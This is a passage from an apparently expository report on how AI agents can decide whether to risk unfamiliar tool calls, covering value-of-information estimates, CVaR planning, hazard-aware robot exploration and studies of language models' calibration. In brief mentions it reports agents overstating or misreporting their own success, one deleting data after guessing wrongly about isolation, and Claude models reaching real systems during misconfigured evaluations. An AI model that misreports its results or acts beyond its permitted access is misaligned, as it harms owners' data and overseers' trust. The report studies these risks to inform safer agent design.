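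A disaster that ends the project leaves the agent in a state with no further rewards or observations. Suppose the agent has safe work worth W left in its session, and a harmful tool would end the session during the test. With the test that never misses, testing first averages 0.9 × (10 + W) − 0.1 × 20 = 7 + 0.9W, which beats skipping the test only if W is below 70. An agent that uses CVaR at a level α above 0.1 tests first only if W is below 100α − 30, which is 20 at α = 0.5.

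If the agent can choose the order, it should do the safe work first. It then averages W + 7, which is 0.1W more than if it tests first. Testing early makes sense only if the result, or the tool itself, would improve the later work.

### The one-step estimate and where it misleads

Exact planning soon becomes impossible. With ten actions and five possible results at each step, ten steps allow about 10¹⁷ different histories. Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, proposed a cheaper estimate. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the long-run payoff of each action, and calculates how much it would gain from learning that payoff exactly. It gains only if an action that looked inferior proves to be the best, or if the apparent best proves worse than the runner-up. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of

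expected payoff + value of perfect information about that payoff.

In a maze with three flags to collect, the best version earned an average reward of 818 over the first 20,000 steps, compared with 269 for the best older method. On a small chain of states, however, an older method did better, with 2,344 against 1,875.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, estimated the payoffs by sampling possible models of the environment and solving each one. One test maze had a trap with a penalty of 10. Most versions of their method did better than an established method that plans with a single best-guess model, because they avoided the trap after a few visits. The trap did not end the run, so the agents could continue after those visits.

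The estimate can mislead an agent that will not get a second chance. Suppose the agent in the running example has one task and cannot make a test call, so it must either use the tool outright or take the fallback. Outright use has an expected payoff of −1, and perfect information about its payoff is worth 9, so outright use scores −1 + 9 = 8, while the fallback scores 0. The agent uses the tool and loses 1 on average. The estimate assumes that the agent learns the payoff in time to act on it, but here the agent learns it only by using the tool. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this optimism, since trying an action once gives one more observation, not perfect knowledge.

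The 1999 version also undervalues precautions. Suppose making a backup lowers the payoff by 0.5 and cuts the harm of the test call from 20 to 2. Backing up and then testing averages 9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 8.3, compared with 7 for testing alone. But in a model where the tool is definitely sound, the agent doesn't need the backup, and in a model where it is definitely harmful, the agent never calls the tool. Solving each model separately and averaging the results therefore gives the backup the same score as a pause with the same loss. A planner that tracks its own uncertainty includes the backup's extra value in its score.

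The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also warns that a one-step value can give a very limited view of how much an agent might learn from an action. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* improves on the estimate by simulating several steps ahead, which takes more computation. In their closing discussion, Dearden, Friedman and Andre themselves describe the true value of information as a decision process over beliefs, which they call extremely large.

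### Applying CVaR to the whole run

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total payoff of a Bayes-adaptive process. This accounts for both the risk that the environment is of a bad kind, which is epistemic uncertainty, and the risk of bad luck in a good environment, because either can lower the total payoff.

The imaginary adversary from the earlier sections can now make bad environments more likely, as well as bad events within each environment. Both kinds of change use up the same budget of 1/α.

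Rigter and colleagues turn this into a game. The state includes the agent's history and a number y, which starts at α and records how much of the budget is left. In each round:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor of its choice, none above 1/y, keeping the total at 1.
3. Chance selects the next state from the altered probabilities.
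4. The new y is the old y times the factor for that state.

The last step is the rule for updating α after each result that kept the agent to its plan in the documentation example.

The adversary can choose from a continuous range of factors, so the planner can't list every move the adversary could make. The algorithm, RA-BAMCP, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its simulations on the branches that look most promising. It considers a few adversary moves at first and adds more as it visits a branch more often. At the setting used in the experiments, a branch with 100,000 visits would have about ten adversary moves. The algorithm chooses each new move by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and picking the factors that might hurt the agent most.

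In the first experiment, the agent starts with 10 units of money and bets up to six times, staking 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 each time. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which averages about 91% under its prior. The second experiment is a driving task with four types of road, each with unknown delays. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, and a stretch of lane takes 7 or 8. Under the agent's prior, the highway is faster on average, at 4.25 against about 7.2, but it can also take much longer. The agent gains 80 on arrival and learns about a type of road by driving on it.

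Rigter and colleagues ran each method 2,000 times, drawing a new environment from the prior each time. The table gives the CVaR of the payoff at the level each method was set to optimise. The last row shows the results for a planner that maximises the average payoff.

| Method | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
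| Value iteration on the full process | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| Value iteration on the average environment | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Planner for averages | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

RA-BAMCP has the best or close to the best result in every column. In the betting game at α = 0.2, the results of the four cautious methods are too close to rank, given standard errors of about 1. Value iteration, which computes a score for every state, needed 8,620 seconds for the betting game, while RA-BAMCP took 18 to 79 seconds per run. On the driving task, RA-BAMCP took more than 200 seconds per run of at most ten moves, which would be slow for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

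In the third row, the agent plans as if its average estimate were the truth. If each bet had a known 9% chance of losing, the chance of losing six in a row would be about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual prior, it is about 1.9%, because some games are bad throughout. One loss should raise the agent's estimate of losing the next bet from 9% to about 55%, but an agent with a fixed estimate never makes this update. An agent that treats its calls to one unfamiliar tool as independent risks would make the same mistake.

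Strong caution greatly lowers the average result in the betting game. At α = 0.03, the best plan is to keep the 10 units, so the agent never bets and never learns whether the game is good. The planner that maximizes the average ends with 59.4 on average but loses everything in its worst 3% of runs. At α = 0.2, RA-BAMCP averages 46.8, so a moderate α keeps most of the benefit of exploring.

The method also has a theoretical problem, because its proof extends the result by Chow and colleagues in which later researchers found a flaw. Hau and colleagues trace the flaw to a saddle-point gap, meaning the answer depends on whether the agent or the adversary commits first. Godbout and Durand say the root cause is the difference between the score the method gives a plan and the CVaR the plan achieves. RA-BAMCP probably inherits the flaw, so it might not find the best plan even with unlimited computation.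 The flaw doesn't affect the figures in the table, because they come from running the plans.

Rigter and colleagues also note that their search has to recalculate the agent's belief at every point in the tree. This rules out complex priors, which an agent may need when it knows little about a tool.

### Why epistemic CVaR alone is not enough

Some methods apply CVaR only to epistemic uncertainty. They average the payoff within each possible environment, then take the CVaR of those averages. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define one such objective, alongside the entropic version described earlier.

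Suppose an unfamiliar tool has a 90% chance of being sound, meaning it never fails, and a 10% chance of being flaky, meaning it fails on one call in five. A failure loses 100, and any other call gains 10. A second, well-understood tool has the same payoffs and fails on one call in fifty. A single call to either tool therefore has a 2% chance of losing 100, and at α = 0.05 the CVaR of the total payoff is −34 for both. Epistemic CVaR is −12 for the unfamiliar tool, which is the average payoff of a flaky tool, and +7.8 for the well-understood one. An agent using epistemic CVaR would call the well-understood tool at any α, even if one failure would end the project.

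*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that it is reasonable to judge a plan by its average outcome when the agent will run it many times in the same environment, because good and bad luck then even out. This may be true of a tool that sometimes wastes a minute, but not of one that can wipe a database.

CVaR of the total payoff still distinguishes the two tools when the agent can test them. At α = 0.2, a single call to either tool scores −1. A free check that identifies flaky tools raises the unfamiliar tool's score to 5, because the agent can then decline to use it if it is flaky. No such check can raise the well-understood tool's score.

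In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's grid-world experiment, mildly risk-averse agents behaved almost identically to risk-neutral ones, while risk-seeking agents explored too much. In their option-pricing experiment, the agent using epistemic CVaR was too cautious. They conclude that risk-averse agents explore less unless they expect to gain much more from exploring.

### Observations that can destroy the observer

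A robot that maps a minefield or a damaged reactor may be destroyed by the hazards it is looking for. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, study how such a robot should choose its path across a grid. In each cell c on the path, the robot believes that there is a hazard with probability b(c), and a hazard destroys it with probability ℓ(c). The chance that the path destroys the robot is

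R = 1 − ∏ (1 − b(c) × ℓ(c)).

Ten cells with a 10% chance of a hazard and a lethality of 70% give R ≈ 52%. Each path then gets the score

information gain − η × w(R)

where η sets how strongly risk counts. The function w comes from behavioural economics and makes small probabilities count for more, or for less, depending on a parameter, here called γ because α is already in use. At γ = 1, w(R) is simply R. At γ = 0.8, a 2% risk counts as about 5%. The robot uses w only to rank paths, and its beliefs about hazards stay the same. In the full version, γ also changes how the robot measures uncertainty when it calculates the information gain.

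When one path is both more informative and more dangerous than another, the robot switches to the safer one once η exceeds

η* = difference in information gain / difference in w(R).

In the running example, the test that never misses gives 0.325 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with a 10% chance of harm. Documentation that misses one harmful tool in five gives 0.229 nats with no risk. If γ = 1, the agent makes the test call when η is below η* = (0.325 − 0.229) / 0.10 ≈ 0.96 and reads the documentation when η is above it.

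In the experiments, a robot that failed made no more observations on its path, and the next one started from the base. The first stage had 13,600 runs of 40 deployments each on 15 × 15 grids. The table gives averages per run.

| Objective | Uncertainty removed (nats) | Robots lost to hazards | All robots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 41.7 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Information minus 2 × R | 38.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
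| Weighted version, η = 2, γ = 1 | 38.9 | 8.0 | 16.1 |
| Weighted version, η = 2, γ = 0.8 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| Information only, R capped at 35% | 8.2 | 1.3 | 10.0 |

A simple penalty on risk cut the losses to hazards by 45% and the information by only 7%, which is a very good trade if robots are expensive. The weighting function added little. The version with γ = 1 did about as well as the simple penalty, and the more cautious version cut the information by more than half. A second stage of 36,000 runs, with more hazard layouts, densities and lethalities, gave similar results.

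Srivastava and colleagues argue that caution can preserve information, because a robot that survives keeps observing. In one of their runs, the robot that sought only information failed after 1 of its 8 planned observations, while the cautious robot completed all 8. On average, though, seeking only information removed the most uncertainty in both stages, probably because a failed robot loses only the observations left on its path, and the next robot continues with the same map.

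An information-only planner overrates dangerous paths because it counts observations the robot may not survive to make. Suppose one path crosses eight cells that each have a 50% chance of containing a hazard, and another crosses eight cells that each have a 10% chance. With the sensor and lethality from the first stage, the planned information is 3.4 nats on the first path and 1.5 on the second. If the robot reads each cell before the hazard can act, it makes an average of only 2.8 observations on the first path and 6.3 on the second. Either path then yields about 1.2 nats on average, but the chance of losing the robot is 97% on the first and 44% on the second. A full Bayes-adaptive planner would make this correction automatically, because it treats a destroyed robot as a state with no more observations.

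### What carries over to tool calls

The robot's calculation depends on facts that an agent with an unknown tool usually lacks. Srivastava and colleagues give their robots the sensor's accuracy (it detects 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cells) and the lethality of a hazard. The agent has no measured miss rate for its test call and does not know where the tool might do damage. Dearden, Friedman and Andre also assume that the possible states and rewards are fixed in advance. If an agent has never considered that a command might also delete the backups, its plan will not account for that outcome.

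The formula for R also treats cells as independent, which fits ten independent tools better than ten calls to one tool. For ten calls to the tool in the running example, it would give a 65% chance of harm. The true figure is 10%, because either all the calls are harmful or none are. The formula also treats every failure alike. This suits identical robots, but an agent that could lose either a temporary file or a production database would have to change η with the stakes.

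The robots also have a different goal. They are there to make a map, so any reduction in uncertainty about hazards counts as success. An agent with a task to finish needs only the facts that affect what it does. Suppose the tool writes its log in one of eight equally likely formats, and the format makes no difference to the task. A call that reveals the format gives 2.08 nats of information, over six times as much as finding out whether the tool is harmful. Under the robots' objective with η = 2 and γ = 1, that call would rank above reading the documentation even if the call had a 92% chance of causing harm.

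The calculated value of information is 0 for learning the log format and 7.0 for reading the documentation. An agent can use entropy to compare two checks that answer the same question equally safely, but only after it knows that the answer could change its decision.

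## Can language-model agents estimate the probabilities well enough?

For all these calculations, an agent with an unfamiliar tool has to supply numbers itself, starting with p, the probability that the tool is harmful. How accurate its estimate of p must be depends on how cautious the agent is. Under the threshold rule for CVaR, with h = 20 and g = 10, p must be below about 1.7% before an agent with α = 0.05 should run a test that never misses.

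| True p | Average value of the test | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.9 | 7 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 4 |
| 1.7% | 9.5 | 0 |
| 3% | 9.1 | −8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | −20 |

A risk-neutral agent would run the test in every row, and at any p up to 33%, so it needs only a rough estimate of p. The cautious agent has to tell a tool with a 1% chance of harm from one with a 5% chance. It turns down a test that scores 4 if it mistakes 1% for 5%, and runs a test that scores −20 if it makes the opposite mistake. For the imperfect test, which misses one harmful tool in five, the limit on p is about 1.1%.

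### Why common accuracy measures say little about small probabilities

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. *ProbGuard* (2026), which describes a method for predicting unsafe model responses, uses ten bins of equal width, so estimates of 1% and 5% fall into the same bin.

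Suppose half the tools an agent meets have a 1% chance of harm and the other half have a 5% chance. One agent swaps these estimates, stating 5% for the safer tools and 1% for the more dangerous ones. Its estimates average 3%, and 3% of the tools turn out to be harmful, so its ECE is zero. Yet it makes the wrong decision every time it chooses whether to run a test. An agent that states a 0% chance of harm for every tool has an ECE of only 0.03.

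The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) splits it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happens when the agent states it. Resolution measures how much those frequencies differ, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. In the example, uncertainty is 0.0291 and dominates the score. Lower scores are better, and an agent with perfect estimates scores 0.0287, while the agent that reverses them scores 0.0303. By this measure, mistaking 5% for 1% is no worse than mistaking 54% for 50%.

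A logarithmic score, which penalises an agent by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, penalises the first mistake about 13 times as much as the second. But the penalty is infinite if the agent states 0% and harm occurs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies how often a language model will produce a rare bad output, proposes a family of scores that avoid this problem and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Penalising underestimates more suits test calls, since an underestimate in the example leads to a loss of 20 and an overestimate to a loss of 4.

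### How many harm-free trials would support the estimate

If each of n independent trials does harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p compatible with no observed harm at 95% confidence, approximately 3/n (the rule of three). To support a bound of 1.7%, an agent's owner needs about 180 trials if none does harm, or about 285 if one does.

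Each trial has to be a different tool. The tool in the running example is harmful on every call or on none, so 180 calls to one sound tool provide no evidence about the next tool. The owner would have to collect about 180 tools that the agent had rated similarly unlikely to be harmful, and find out whether each one is. Even if each tool really had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be only a 16% chance that all 180 were harmless, so an accurate agent would usually fail this check. A benchmark of 100 cases cannot support the bound even if nothing goes wrong in any of them.

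### Whether an answer is right

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on estimating quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Each model gave a range meant to contain the true order of magnitude with a stated probability. The 99% ranges contained it only about 65% of the time.

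This coverage stayed roughly the same whether the researchers asked for 90% or 99.8%. The models put the ends of the range in about the same place each time, so a stated tail probability of 10% meant much the same as one of 1%. Epstein and colleagues suggest, as an assumption that fits the results, that a model reasons as if it could see only part of the distribution, without the far tails.

Models seem better at ranking risks than at estimating their size. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), which covers 31 datasets, the models' risk scores were often too high or too low across a whole dataset, even when they ranked the cases usefully. An agent with this problem might know which of two tools is riskier without knowing whether either tool's risk is below 1.7%.

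### Whether the agent will succeed at a task

An agent's confidence that it can do a task is closer to the estimate a test call requires, because the outcome depends on what happens when the agent acts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve.

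Experience did not reliably correct the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, the models received nine paid tasks in a row and saw the result of each one they attempted. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. On the ninth task, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer software repairs and updated their predictions after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

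Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked the same question about later models, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large code changes. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The last two columns show the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

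| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | Ranking before the attempt | Ranking after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the ranking, though with 100 tasks the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Confidence usually fell during the attempt, by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for tasks that failed gave a 70% or higher chance of success.

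An agent can also misread the result of an action it has just taken. In the simulated robot tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), models tended to overestimate their success, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude never failed a trial, so it had no failures to misreport. In a test call, this mistake raises the miss rate m because the agent treats a harmful call as a pass. The Gemini CLI deletion described earlier followed this pattern.

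None of these results measures p directly. Most failed coding tasks do no damage. Failure was also common in these experiments, whereas harm from a tool should be rare. Developers have since released newer models. But the results give no reason to trust an agent's small stated probabilities without checking them.

### Future events

Language models have done best at forecasting public events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench scores predictions on questions whose answers are not yet known. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal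 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These systems had information that an agent with an unfamiliar tool lacks. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market price. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. On the benchmark's other questions, systems can extrapolate from a published time series.

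"Will this call destroy data?" is also a conditional question, because it asks what will happen if the agent acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes tests that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year before the post, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts the author consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

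*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were overconfident about likely events but "decently well-calibrated" for events with less than a 10% chance. Because this result groups together all events below 10%, it doesn't show that the models can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

### Whether a tool call will do harm

No one appears to have measured whether language models' stated probabilities of harm from unfamiliar tools match how often harm occurs. This would require collecting probabilities for many tools and then finding out which ones did damage. Researchers have instead tested whether models can apply labels such as "destructive", or whether a safeguard helps an agent finish its task.

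The agent often has little information to work from. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets publishers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In a census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that publishers had marked only 3.1% as destructive. Of the 1,856 tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), 65% had only a basic description and 7% mentioned security.

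Models do better when they can read the source code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two recent models label tools as destructive or not, and used a third to settle disagreements. People who checked a sample agreed with the result for 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models labelled as destructive an action that people judged reversible or harmless. Errors in that direction suit a cautious agent. But finding no missed harms among 56 tools doesn't rule out a 5% rate of them, and an agent calling a remote service usually can't see its code.

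Deciding what counts as harm is also hard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI assistance, his ratings matched 75 and were higher for 67. Some disagreements depended on whether to assume that an outsider had seen a change before someone reversed it. In one case, the AI suggested rating a browser search tool as read-only because it missed the tool's option to save output to a file.

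Waghmare and Sufi placed 21.5% of the tools in the highest class. If an agent took that as its starting estimate of p, documentation that misses one harmful tool in five would lower it to 5.2%, which is still too high at α = 0.05. To get p below 1.7%, the documentation could miss only about one harmful tool in sixteen. The true p for an ordinary task may be much lower, since the class includes tools that send messages, and most messages do no harm. But the agent would have to estimate p for a particular call from the tool's class, and no one has checked how accurate such an estimate would be.

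*NEXUS* (2026) comes closest to producing a calibrated probability of harm. It scores an agent's plan on nine features, such as its length and whether it includes irreversible steps, then adjusts the scores using held-out cases. This adjustment cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of about 6.5. However, the scorer is a statistical model separate from the agent, and its developers used 428 synthetic cases, setting aside about 64 for the final test. Even if all 64 had been harmless, they could not support an upper bound on the rate of harm lower than 4.7%.

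*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible a tool call is from 0 to 1, using rules that people wrote for each tool. The score describes the weakest step in the planned recovery, not how often calls do harm. Blocking calls with low scores improved the average task reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, but Kang and colleagues note that this does not directly measure prevented harm.

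*Contract2Tool* (2026) uses a tool's schema, its documentation and records of past calls to infer what the tool requires and what it changes. Agents using these inferences succeeded on 98% of tasks, compared with 99% when they had the correct descriptions. The records mattered because they showed changes that documentation can omit. An agent using a tool for the first time has no such records, but it can create some by making a test call.

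### How large a loss could be

The agent also needs h and H, and no one appears to have measured how well models estimate the damage from a tool call. Errors in these estimates are as serious as errors in p. If a test call would do 200 of harm instead of 20, the limit on p at α = 0.05 falls from 1.7% to 0.24%, and the number of clean trials needed rises from 180 to about 1,260.

The nearest evidence is about estimates of other quantities. The ranges that Epstein and colleagues collected were much too narrow, so if models estimated damage in the same way, their ranges would often miss the worst cases. But models can also err in the other direction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast series that grew faster and faster until something broke the trend, such as epidemics before a public-health intervention. They asked for five percentiles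 of each forecast, the highest being the 90th.

More capable models gave worse forecasts of these series, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy in simulated epidemics. The more capable models extended the growth further, so their 90th-percentile forecasts were far above the actual values. When growth was linear and the series could still crash, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. In a hyperinflation example, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

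In forecasts about a strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but did worse when they had to forecast amounts. So a model that is good at predicting whether something will happen may be bad at predicting how large it will be. A 90th percentile also doesn't describe the worst 1% of losses, which matter most to a cautious agent.

### Ways to obtain an estimate

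Any model can be asked to state a probability, but the wording of the request affects the answer. Kaddour and colleagues lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct. Its estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so the agent became less confident but no better at spotting failures. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, estimates fell more for failed work than for good work, though this difference could be due to chance. A similar instruction, such as "list the ways this call could destroy data", might help an agent assess an unknown tool.

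A second method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words or numbers. Epstein and colleagues compared this with stated ranges for GPT-4o-mini:

| Coverage requested | Stated range | Range from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities gave better coverage throughout, but the 99% range still missed the answer ten times as often as it should have. GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the three commercial models whose provider revealed enough of these probabilities.

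Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers "harmful". With 20 samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%, and a model that answers "harmful" 5% of the time has a 36% chance of answering "safe" all 20 times. More samples make the count more precise, but the count only measures how consistent the model is. If the model has never learned that a command can delete backups, every sample will contain the same mistake.

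Consulting several models may not solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before each coding task began, whether the attempt would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts, for example, whether its answer is right. Probes could in principle pick up doubt that the model doesn't express. But users of commercial models usually cannot see the activations, and someone has to train the probe on labelled examples. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) list probes among the options but use stated confidence because it works with any model. No one seems to have tested whether a probe can predict harm from unfamiliar tools.

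### Why recalibration needs similar past cases

Recalibration corrects estimates after the model has produced them. The owner collects past estimates with their outcomes and fits a curve that maps each stated probability to how often the predicted event happened. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never goes down. Ding and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions from 0.618 to 0.029.

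Recalibrating with a rising curve changes the estimates but keeps their order. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01, but its score for telling successes from failures stayed at 0.58, so the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to its overall success rate of 35%. In the earlier example of tools with a 1% or 5% chance of harm, recalibrating an agent that cannot tell the two groups apart gives 3% for every tool. The agent is then perfectly calibrated but declines every test, even though half of them would each score 4.

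Models can estimate probabilities well when they have closely related cases to work from. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 estimated an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing the other results. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, which is good for rates that can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. But the average error on a single estimate was 4.5 to 6.1 points, about three times the 1.7% limit.

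An unfamiliar tool has no comparable cases from which to correct the agent's estimate. Suppose an owner finds that when the agent states a 5% chance of harm for well-known database commands, harm follows 10% of the time. The agent's estimate for those commands reflects what the model has read about them. The same estimate for a new tool may reflect only a reassuring name, so there is no reason to expect the correction from 5% to 10% to hold.

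Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found a similar problem when they trained small models to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions. In a simulated office, the models learned to do this for the tools they had practised on. But they had learned to rely on the tools' names, and they lost much of the habit when given an online shop's tools instead. Labels describing each tool's effects helped only a little.

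An owner can use a broader class, such as all tools from unknown publishers that write to a database. A broader class contains more past cases, but they resemble the new tool less.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods widen a model's ranges until they contain the truth as often as they should. They do not assume that the model is calibrated. Epstein and colleagues used the following procedure, where δ is the error rate the user will accept:

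1. Collect n past questions with known answers and the model's range for each.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its range, using a negative number if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances and take the one in position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that distance to both ends of every new range.

The new range then contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. In the experiment, close to 99% of the new 99% ranges contained the truth. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely.

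The same reasoning can put a limit on losses without any estimate from a model. If the owner has the losses from 59 past calls to different tools, and the next call is exchangeable with them, each of the 60 calls is equally likely to have the largest loss. The chance that the new loss exceeds all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The rule of three needs more cases because it gives 95% confidence in the bound from one particular set of calls, whereas the 1.7% is an average over all the sets of 59 the owner might have collected, some of which would be unusually mild.

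The limit doesn't restrict how much larger the new loss might be. If the first 59 calls lost at most 20, the sixtieth could still lose 100,000.

The guarantee is also an average over all tools. Suppose 95% of an agent's calls go to familiar tools that never do harm, and 5% go to unfamiliar tools that do harm 30% of the time. Then 1.5% of all calls do harm, so a guarantee that at most 1.7% do harm holds overall but is badly wrong for the unfamiliar tools. If the agent starts a job where every tool is unfamiliar, exchangeability fails and even the average guarantee no longer holds. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones, but only if the records contain such cases and they know how the mix of tools has changed.

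### The belief that the environment is a sandbox

Some actions that would otherwise be harmful are safe in a sandbox, an isolated environment where damage doesn't matter. The agent may know exactly what a command does but not whether it is in a sandbox. Using the example's numbers, suppose a command gains 10 in a sandbox and does 20 of harm on a live system, and let p be the chance that the environment is not a sandbox. At α = 0.05, the agent should run the command only if it is at least 98.3% sure it is in a sandbox. If the harm is 100, it needs to be about 99.5% sure.

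The probability of this belief is worth estimating separately because, if the sandbox is really a live system, every call that relied on the belief becomes dangerous at once.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions had described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the evaluations were misconfigured (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*).

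An instruction that calls the environment a sandbox is therefore evidence with its own error rate. The agent can check further without running the risky command, for example by reading the database address in its configuration or checking whether its credentials belong to a production account. The owner can often check more reliably, because they can test the isolation before the session starts. The agent in the PocketOS deletion said it had guessed wrongly about the isolation, and no one appears to have measured how often agents guess correctly.

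## Given good estimates, do language-model agents choose well?

An agent can state a good probability and then ignore it. In the running example, using the tool outright beats the fallback only if the chance of harm is below 9.1%. An agent that puts the chance at 10% and still uses the tool outright has made a mistake that better calibration won't fix. Researchers look for such mistakes by giving a model the probabilities, or asking for its own, and comparing its choice with the one those probabilities imply.

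### Handing the agent its probabilities

Ding and colleagues ran this comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates the relevant probabilities separately and writes them into the prompt before the model decides what to do. In each of their three tasks, a correct final answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong one receives 0, and every check beforehand multiplies the reward by a discount factor.

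In the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box, or check one first and have its eventual reward multiplied by d. It only needs to consider the likeliest remaining box. Let q be the probability that this box holds the prize, and V the value of carrying on with the other boxes if it turns out to be empty. Then

value of committing = q

value of checking = d × [q + (1 − q) × V]

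and the agent takes the larger. V comes from the same comparison on the remaining boxes. The last box is worth 1, because the prize must be in it.

In one of the study's examples, the boxes have probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and d is 0.2. Committing to the likeliest box is worth 0.68. Checking it first is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, so the agent should commit at once.

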